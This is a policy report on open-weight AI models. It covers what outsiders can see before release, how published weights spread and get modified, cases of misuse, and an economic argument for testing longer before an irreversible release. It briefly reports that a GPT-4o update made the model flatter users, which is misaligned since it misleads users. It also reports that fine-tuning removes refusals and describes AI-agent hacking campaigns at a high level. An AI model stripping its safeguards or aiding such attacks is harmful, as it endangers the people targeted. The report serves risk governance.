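# Seeing open-weight AI models before release, and why their release cannot be undone

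## Open weights, the path to release, and what outsiders can see

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model on their own computers, without using the developer's servers. The developer cannot recall the copies. A government, safety researcher or developer that wants evidence for deciding whether the model should be released must therefore gather it before the weights are uploaded. A model's pre-release visibility is what people outside the developer can learn about it by then.

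### Weights, and how far "open" goes

The AI systems that write text and code today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the model's skills down as instructions. A model's knowledge of chemistry and its trained refusal to help build a chemical weapon are both stored in its weights, and a person who can edit them can try to remove the refusal while keeping the chemistry knowledge.

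Open-weight models can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which is still far too much for a home graphics card. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone. By that rule, K3.1 Pro at half a byte per weight needs about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips. These cost around $32,000 each in early 2025, so a dozen would cost just under $400,000, though they can also be rented. Many other open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop or phone.

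Users of a closed model send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed host, through an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which other programs can query the model). They receive the model's answers but never its weights.

Open-weight models are often called "open source", but that overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, whereas a model can't be rebuilt from its weights. That would take the training data and training code, which developers usually keep private, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI that requires the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none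 supplied it. Mozilla's technology chief does cite one fuller release, by a Swiss public consortium, that included weights, data and training code. For misuse, though, the weights matter most, because a person needs them to repurpose a model.

Most weights come with a licence. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro allows use, modification and redistribution, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. Such terms may bind a firm with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop someone who means harm. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

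At the end of 2026, the main open-weight developers are mostly Chinese: Moonshot (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan) and Xiaomi (MiMo). Mistral in France and Meta and Nvidia in the United States also publish weights. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, has published the gpt-oss models. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the most capable open-weight models are mainly Chinese and trail the best closed models by a matter of months. Most of the top models by popularity on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open weights, are also Chinese, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report.

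### From training data to download

A developer starts by choosing which text, code and images to train on. This is the first chance to limit what a model will be able to do, and outsiders seldom hear about these choices at the time. Moonshot did disclose that it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to company figures reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the finished model solved 81% of the problems in a hacking test called xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The test is Moonshot's own, so outsiders can't verify either number.

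The next stage is pre-training, a long run in which the model learns most of its general knowledge from the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and can test them before it ends. A firm that rents chips to the developer may have an idea of the run's scale, but hardly any other outsiders do unless the developer discloses it or a law requires it to report.

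The result is a base model, which developers make usable through post-training. They train it further on selected examples and on tasks with a reward for success (reinforcement learning), and usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. Any such further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning, whether it is done by the developer or by someone who has downloaded the model. Post-training used to be a minor step, but it now accounts for a growing share of new capability. For example, in its launch post for K3.1 Pro on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes the model as its earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's internal test of long coding jobs rose from about 56% to 61%.

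Outsiders already had K3's weights when K3.1 Pro appeared, so they knew a good deal about the model it was built on, but they could not tell from those weights what the new round of training had added. Leaving cybersecurity data out of a new round does not by itself remove what the base model has already learned.

The developer then runs benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score) and, if it is careful, tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Normally only its staff see the full results. Some closed developers let outside evaluators in at this stage, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get days when they need weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test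 advanced models for their governments. UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Among open developers, Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues note.

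The public first gets access to a model at the API launch, when anyone with an account can query it, subject to any filters and usage limits the developer has set. For a closed model, the path normally ends here. An open-weight developer still has to publish the weights, and the time between the API launch and that publication is the preview window. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November and met that deadline. It had earlier launched K3 through an API first as well. A developer can also publish the weights on launch day, which leaves no preview window.

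Developers publish a model's weights by uploading them. Moonshot put its files on Hugging Face, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could then deploy the model independently.

### What the developer gives up

An open-weight developer has the same controls as a closed one until it uploads the weights. Solaiman and colleagues write that a developer can use a hosted API to monitor requests, limit how many each user sends, and identify and block abusers. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can change the model on its own servers, which gives every user the new version at once, or switch the model off if the flaw is bad enough.

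None of these controls reaches a downloaded copy. The developer does not see what people ask it and has no account to close. It can publish a corrected version, but this helps only if people running the old one choose to install it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open one. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM weights, so this description comes from inside the industry as well as from its critics. Release also weakens safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Filters that a host places around the model stay on the host's servers, and fine-tuning can remove refusals trained into the weights. Irreversible diffusion means the spread of copies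 and altered versions that nobody can recall.

The contrast has limits. Closed developers see the requests their customers send but much less of what the customers do with the answers, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Moonshot also keeps its full set of controls over the copy of K3.1 Pro that it hosts, though these are less effective because a user it bans can switch to another host or host the model themselves.

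### A ladder of visibility

Outsiders can know more or less about a model before its weights are public. From least to most:

| What an outsider has | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a model is in training | Asking questions, preparing tests | Its size, its abilities, whether anyone will release it |
| Its training compute: the total arithmetic used, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | A rough guess at general capability | Particular skills, and what the choice of data added or removed |
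| The release plan: dates, and whether weights will follow | Scheduling tests, picking out the releases that nobody can reverse | What the model can do |
| The developer's own test results | Comparison with other models | How hard the developer tried, and what it left out |
| Query access | Independent tests of the model in its present form | What it could do after modification |
| The weights and checkpoints | Fine-tuning, removal of refusals, study of the internals, comparison between stages of training | The training data, unless the developer shares it |

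The order reflects how much an outsider could conclude, and outsiders can skip steps. For example, a blog post can reveal a release plan while the training compute stays secret.

The higher levels of access can be divided further. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators send queries and read outputs, from grey-box access, where they can also fine-tune the model on their own data or see the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, and white-box access, where they can examine and change its internal states. Much of this can happen on the developer's own servers, so an evaluator can query a mid-training checkpoint, or a version of the model without refusals, without receiving the model's files. Access beyond querying the release version matters particularly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it, and a misuser can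 therefore change the model that the evaluator tested. Charnock and colleagues single out fine-tuning access as especially valuable for this reason.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Deeper access can leak trade secrets or, at worst, the weights themselves, and supervising visitors takes staff time. The risk of theft is serious for a company that sells access to a closed model, but it seems much less serious for one that will give the weights to everyone in two weeks. Such a company still has training data and methods to protect, and perhaps a few days' lead over rivals, but it has already decided to release the weights, which would otherwise justify the most caution.

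Outsiders may work with a closed model for years and never be able to do more than query it. When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone with enough hardware can get full access that day. The research that follows is often better than anything a closed developer permits. Tse and colleagues list independent audits, study of the model's internals, and attack tests with the same tools that real attackers would use. The findings can improve the next model or warn people who run the current one, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the current model.

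Before an open-weight model is published, it matters what people can learn about it, who can learn it, and which decisions are still open when they do. A warning about the training data is most useful before pre-training starts, because acting on it later may mean repeating the most expensive step. A finding from the preview window comes too late to change the data before pre-training, but the developer can still withhold the weights or spend another month on safeguards. A government that cannot stop a release may still want enough notice for software companies to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find, which could take longer than the twelve days between K3.1 Pro's launch and its upload.

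## How published weights spread and what can still be done afterwards

On 27 July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the model it later trained further into K3.1 Pro. By the end of that month, at most four days later, Hugging Face held a version converted for use on local machines, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report.

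### From one upload to many copies

Published weights are ordinary files on a hub such as Hugging Face. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that K3's weights come in 96 pieces totaling about 1.56 terabytes. Anyone who downloads all the pieces has the same model as the developer and can upload it elsewhere, for example to ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Companies that use a model heavily often keep their own copy and never go back to the original page.

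People can also share copies without a hub. In peer-to-peer systems, the best known of which is BitTorrent, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down.

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in 2023. In February it had offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites, including GitHub, and some pages disappeared, but people who already had the files went on sharing them. Within weeks hobbyists had compressed the smallest version enough to run on a laptop. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left little reason to contain the original. Meta had never given the public permission to copy the original files, so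 it was in a better legal position than a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence, which gives everyone that permission.

Many people change the model before they pass it on, most often to make it smaller. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, shrinks the files and the memory the model needs but somewhat reduces its quality. Developers of the big model families seldom supply versions in GGUF, the usual file format for running models locally, so volunteers make them. People download Qwen models in this format about 39.6 million times a month, according to 华尔街见闻.

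Other users train the model further. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of modified models sorted by original developer, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen. About 94,000 of these are adapters, small files of changes that a user applies to the original weights. Another 29,000 are fine-tunes, and fewer than 10,000 are compressed versions. Someone who makes an adapter can share it without the original model, since everyone can get that elsewhere. People also merge models by combining the weights of several into one. The table's merge column shows zero for all twenty developers ranked, so merges are probably missing or counted under another type.

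*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release in 2025, and that making them takes little expertise or money. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can therefore download one without knowing how to make it. Developers can train a model to resist such changes, but Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards. Some people download these versions for harmless reasons, since refusals also get in the way of security researchers and novelists.

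The last step is commercial hosting, in which a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Most people use the largest models this way and never handle the weights. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models.

### What the download figures measure

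*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most careful public count of open-model downloads. It covers about 1,500 of the main open language models and uses daily readings of Hugging Face's public download counters since July 2025, with older data from the site. By March 2026 the models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, while American models accounted for 723 million and European models for 163 million.

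These numbers don't measure how many copies of a model exist or how many people use it. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so a company's automated tests can add thousands of downloads without adding any users. Downloads can also understate use, because a cloud company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Downloads from ModelScope and other hubs aren't included. Lambert and Brand argue that the trends are still reliable because other measures of use move in the same direction.

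Company claims need more caution. In August 2026 Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads for Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported this as the total for the previous six months, while Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* gives the same number as the total since the first release. Hugging Face's figure for Qwen that summer was 2.045 billion. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted on its site, according to the summer report quoted by Constellation Research (2026). Some of the difference may come from other platforms, but outsiders have no good way to check.

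Most downloads are also of models that hardly anyone worries about. Among models whose size Hugging Face knows, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads ever made, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model that helps search engines compare sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Still, people download gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Models with over 70 billion weights made up 88% of the downloads of Moonshot's models in 2026. The exact totals matter little for recalling a model, since one surviving copy is enough to make more.

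### Who can run a copy and who can keep one

Hardware is the main obstacle left after release. According to Digital Trends, K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at any one step, but which ones it uses keeps changing, so the machine needs quick access to all of them. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, call for at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. Mozilla's configuration for K3 lists 64 or more chips. Mozilla's report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it.

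Meta's Muse Glimmer, published in August 2026, has about 30 billion weights, and its compressed version takes up less than 20 gigabytes. It runs on one well-equipped machine. Models of this size are somewhat less capable than the best ones. In a Mozilla chart cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 40, 23 points below the top score.

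None of this limits who can store the weights. All of K3 fits on a two-terabyte home computer drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection can download it in about three and a half hours. Someone who can't run it today can keep the files until hardware gets cheaper or a better compression method appears, or can rent a server for an afternoon. The cost of hardware therefore delays misuse of the largest models but doesn't prevent it, and the length of the delay depends on chip prices, which the developer doesn't control.

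There is some evidence that cost matters to attackers. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had not yet recorded an incident involving K3 and believed hackers found it too expensive to run, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. But K3 was new at the time, and TeamT5 said it can't always tell which model an attacker used.

### The evidence of misuse

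The clearest case involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Publishing the weights mattered directly because the offenders use altered models that no responsible host would offer.

The link to published weights is harder to establish for cyberattacks. TeamT5 says that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, but it can't say how much of the increase AI caused. It has obtained scripts and logs in which such groups use DeepSeek's models, for instance to write code that exploits a vulnerability. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said DeepSeek is popular partly because its cyber safeguards are weak, which would mean that attackers often have no refusals to remove. Hackers have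 also used closed models. A Chinese company that sells hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

The American security company CrowdStrike reported the most detailed case on 29 October 2026. A China-linked group that it calls VAPOR PANDA had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

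CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop of about 140 successful break-ins, but this count includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

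The finding is good evidence that a model from an open-weight developer can help a small team attack many targets at once, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing weights, because it is unclear from press accounts whether the group ran DeepSeek from downloaded files or paid for access through an API. If it used an API, the host could have seen the requests and closed the account, as with any closed model. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an attacker without DeepSeek might have tried one of those and met stricter safeguards. A human operator gave instructions throughout, and Google's threat researchers say there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

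In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3 when it published the weights, according to The Indian Express, so reading that much would cost about $4,200 before any discounts. That could deter a petty criminal, but probably not an intelligence service.

### Levers that remain after release

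In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively, so it restored the previous version. It can't do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss, because other people have their own copies. Governments and companies can still influence who uses a published model and how, but mostly through businesses and websites rather than by controlling the copies themselves.

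Licences mainly constrain companies that fear a lawsuit. Like the K3.1 Pro licence, K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. It also requires very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K3" in their products. Moonshot could add safety conditions to its agreements with large hosts, but the published duties concern money and branding, and firms that use the model only internally are exempt from them. Many licences impose even fewer conditions. In 2026, Hugging Face counted 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights, and 81% of them came with the standard Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which let anyone modify, redistribute and sell the model.

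A hub can take a model down, which would interrupt most new downloads because people concentrate on a few pages. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads. Removal would also break automated systems that download the files each time they run. Existing copies would survive, including those on hubs in other countries. The developer of ARTEX withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, yet copies still circulate, including translated versions and a paid edition. ARTEX is a program and much smaller than K3, but a 20-gigabyte model is not much harder to share. A determined attacker would look for another source, so removal mostly stops people who would not bother.

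Duties on hosts and cloud companies could reach further, at least for the largest models. Few people own eight GB300 chips, so most users of K3 depend on someone who does. A host can monitor and ban its customers as a closed developer can, and governments could require this of hosts within their jurisdiction. A cloud company that only rents out servers can do less, since it may know who the customer is without seeing what they ask the model. These duties would not affect models run on home computers, and a customer banned from using one of the largest models can look for a host abroad.

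Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. In his opening example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. One letter was enough because every request went through Anthropic. For K3, a government would have to find and persuade each host separately, and it would still miss everyone who runs the model privately. Chip controls are more promising because they can limit who runs the largest models even after the weights are public, but they do little about a model that fits on one graphics card.

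Sanctions on a developer can cut it off from chips, customers and foreign partners. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware. Punishing the company for that might affect its next model, but not the K3 files that others already have. Moonshot could still withhold the next model's weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen. A country could also ban its own companies from using a particular model, but this would mainly restrict firms that obey the law, and the government would have to decide how to treat models derived from the banned one. Of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese ones, according to Global Times. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of that year were also fine-tuned, compressed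 or converted versions of Chinese models.

Any rule about derivatives depends on knowing where a model came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model in a tag, and Lambert and Brand rely on this tag for their counts. If an uploader leaves it out, others have to look for traces. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the case of Rakuten AI 3.0, which was launched in March as Japan's largest model and partly paid for by a government programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. That worked because the files were public and nobody had removed the clues. Casper and colleagues count the tracing of models among the field's unsolved technical problems. When tracing succeeds, it can help investigators decide whom to warn about a flaw or hold responsible, but it can't find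 a modified copy on a private server.

Better defences help no matter which model an attacker has or where it came from. After the VAPOR PANDA attacks, CrowdStrike advised organisations to update equipment connected to the internet, replace keys and passwords after a suspected leak, and monitor servers in real time, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). Nearly all of this was good practice before AI. For biological weapons, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker may need however good the model's advice is. Open models can also help defenders. Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in by American models.

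But defences take time to put in place, and someone who downloads a model can start looking for weak systems on the day of release. Developers can give defenders a head start. The reporters Ding and Anderson write that before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems.

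## Why an irreversible release justifies earlier testing

Developers can do little to prevent harm after they upload a model's weights, so their best chances come before release. That doesn't settle how long they should wait, because testing takes time and nobody benefits from the weights until they are released. Economists have studied irreversible choices like this since the 1970s, when they were asking whether to build on wild land.

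### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental damage can itself be a reason to restrict a project. Fisher (1997) restated the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it wild, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild, but can still choose between the two only if the land was left wild in the first period.

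Suppose that in the second period development will be worth either 100 more than wilderness or 80 less, with equal odds. On average it is worth 10 more, so a planner who looks only at averages builds at once. A planner who waits to learn which case holds builds only in the good one, gaining 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 50. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, the value of what the planner learns by delaying an irreversible act. Waiting is the better choice if the first-period benefits given up are less than 40.

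In general, let B(1,θ) be the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0,θ) that of wild land, where θ stands for everything the planner doesn't know yet. With E for the average over the possible values of θ, the quasi-option value is:

E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}] − max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}

This is never negative, because someone who knows the facts before choosing does at least as well on average as someone who doesn't. The planner doesn't need to be cautious either, since the example counts a loss of 80 as exactly 80. But the formula leaves out any losses from waiting. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that it captures the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve.

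Fisher points out that waiting is valuable only because the planner learns something and is still free to act on it. A developer that holds its weights back for two months learns very little if it doesn't test them, and even if it tests thoroughly, it can't use what it learns if it will publish on a fixed date whatever the results. Waiting would also lose most of its value if the developer could reverse a release, because it could publish the model, watch what happened and withdraw it if necessary.

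### A model of the release decision

The following calculation applies the same reasoning to AI, using numbers invented for illustration. A new AI model has a dangerous flaw with probability p. Testing before release finds the flaw with probability q, and the developer then fixes it. An unfixed flaw does harm h every month. In a closed model, the harm lasts d months, until the developer notices the flaw and fixes it on its own servers. In an open-weight model, it lasts L months, until the flaw no longer adds risk because other models offer the same capability or defences have caught up. Testing delays the release by t months, and each month of delay loses benefits worth b.

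Testing is worth the delay if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the benefits lost:

- open-weight model: pqhL > bt
- closed model: pqhd > bt

If p = 0.05, q = 0.6, h = 100, d = 0.5 and L = 12, there is a 3% chance that the model has a flaw that testing finds. Testing therefore prevents an average of 3 units of harm for every month the flaw would have lasted. That comes to 36 units for the open model, where the flaw would last 12 months, and 1.5 for the closed one, where it would last half a month. If a month of delay is as bad as 10 units of harm, the open developer can justify up to 3.6 months of testing and the closed developer about five days.

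The open model justifies a wait 24 times as long, a ratio equal to L divided by d. The ratio doesn't depend on how common flaws are or how good the tests are, but the length of the wait does. If only one model in 200 had such a flaw, the open developer could justify waiting eleven days.

With these numbers, publishing the open model untested would still be better than never publishing it, because over twelve months it would bring benefits of 120 and an average harm of 60. As with the land, a release can be premature even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

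Treating q as fixed is a simplification, because the first week of testing usually finds more than the tenth. The developer should keep testing as long as another week raises the chance of finding the flaw enough that the expected harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost to delay, which are about 2.3 per week here. The required increase is 4 percentage points for the open developer and 92 for the closed developer.

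The calculation also assumes that the developer can fix whatever it finds. If it can't, it has to withhold the model, and the public loses the benefits meanwhile. Withholding the model for twelve months loses benefits of 120 and prevents harm of 1,200, which shortens the justified wait only slightly, to 3.2 months. For a minor flaw, with h below 10, the developer would do better to release the model unfixed. False alarms add further losses, because a developer may withhold a harmless model.

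The gap between open and closed models may also be smaller than d = 0.5 implies. A closed developer can stop a model from helping an attacker within days, but it can't retrieve stolen files or end an epidemic. A short period of access may be enough to cause most of the damage from these harms, so even a closed model warrants long testing.

### How soon an equal model would appear anyway

The twelve-month assumption is the easiest to dispute. If someone else would publish an equally capable open model in four months anyway, holding this one back prevents only four months of harm, so L falls to 4 and the ratio to 8.

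| Case | Months of harm | Average harm that testing prevents | Longest justified wait (b = 10) | Ratio to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.5 | 1.5 | about 5 days | 1 |
| Open, no equal for a year | 12 | 36 | 3.6 months | 24 |
| Open, equal in four months | 4 | 12 | about 5 weeks | 8 |
| Open, equal in two months | 2 | 6 | about 18 days | 4 |

Several organisations have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. The most detailed study of hacking skills is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave each model 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched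 a closed model five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker closed model seven months older than it. AISI concludes from the two kinds of test that leading open models lag behind closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

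AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The study can't show how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose cyber skills jumped in April 2026. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, takes the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest.

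Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged the best models in general capability by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the older one. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger still, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because closed developers don't always release their best models.

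Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer, but none comes close to a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber skills for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, so the gap has not clearly kept shrinking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the American government's figure for overall capability. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

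They also differ slightly from L, because they measure the time from a closed model to the first open model that matches it. That would be L for a closed developer thinking of publishing its best weights. For a company whose model is the best open one, L depends on how soon another open model catches up, which can be sooner. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 came out 57 days after DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored higher, and Kimi K2.6 came out 83 days after K2.5 and scored higher again. These score differences are smaller than the margins of error, and a dangerous skill may not spread as fast as general ability. But for many leading open models, an L of two or three months is more realistic than twelve, which puts the ratio between 4 and 6.

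The objection therefore weakens the case for long delays, but there is still a case for testing open models more than closed ones. The objection also depends on what other developers do. An equal model won't appear in four months if its developer finds the same flaw and holds the model back. If every company publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true, but a testing practice shared by most companies would lengthen L for all of them.

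### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The claim that an equally capable model would appear anyway is part of a broader argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. It found that research at the time was insufficient to establish this risk for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

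*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists six steps for assessing the risk that releasing an open model adds. The analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how much risk and how much defence would exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the release adds, estimates how hard it is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. This method helps analysts avoid blaming a model for repeating information already available in library books.

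The US government adopted the same measure a few months later. President Biden had ordered a review of open weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and, among other things, measure the lag between closed and open models. NTIA also recognized that, under this approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model, which would be too late for open weights.

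Another weakness is that small increases in risk accumulate, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" scenario. Each release may add only slightly to the risk from existing technology, but it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, someone assessing them one at a time might approve them all, even though the total risk would have risen by 63%.

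OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, before it published the weights in August 2025, show how this could happen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download. A marginal-risk test could have cleared each open model in turn, even though the best models on the biology test, including open ones, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

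The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators first set a fixed level of tolerable risk. Such a limit works best for the first open model to exceed it. Once that model is public, withholding a similar one protects few people and has the same drawbacks as before. Under a fixed limit, testing therefore matters most for models that might have a dangerous capability no other open model has.

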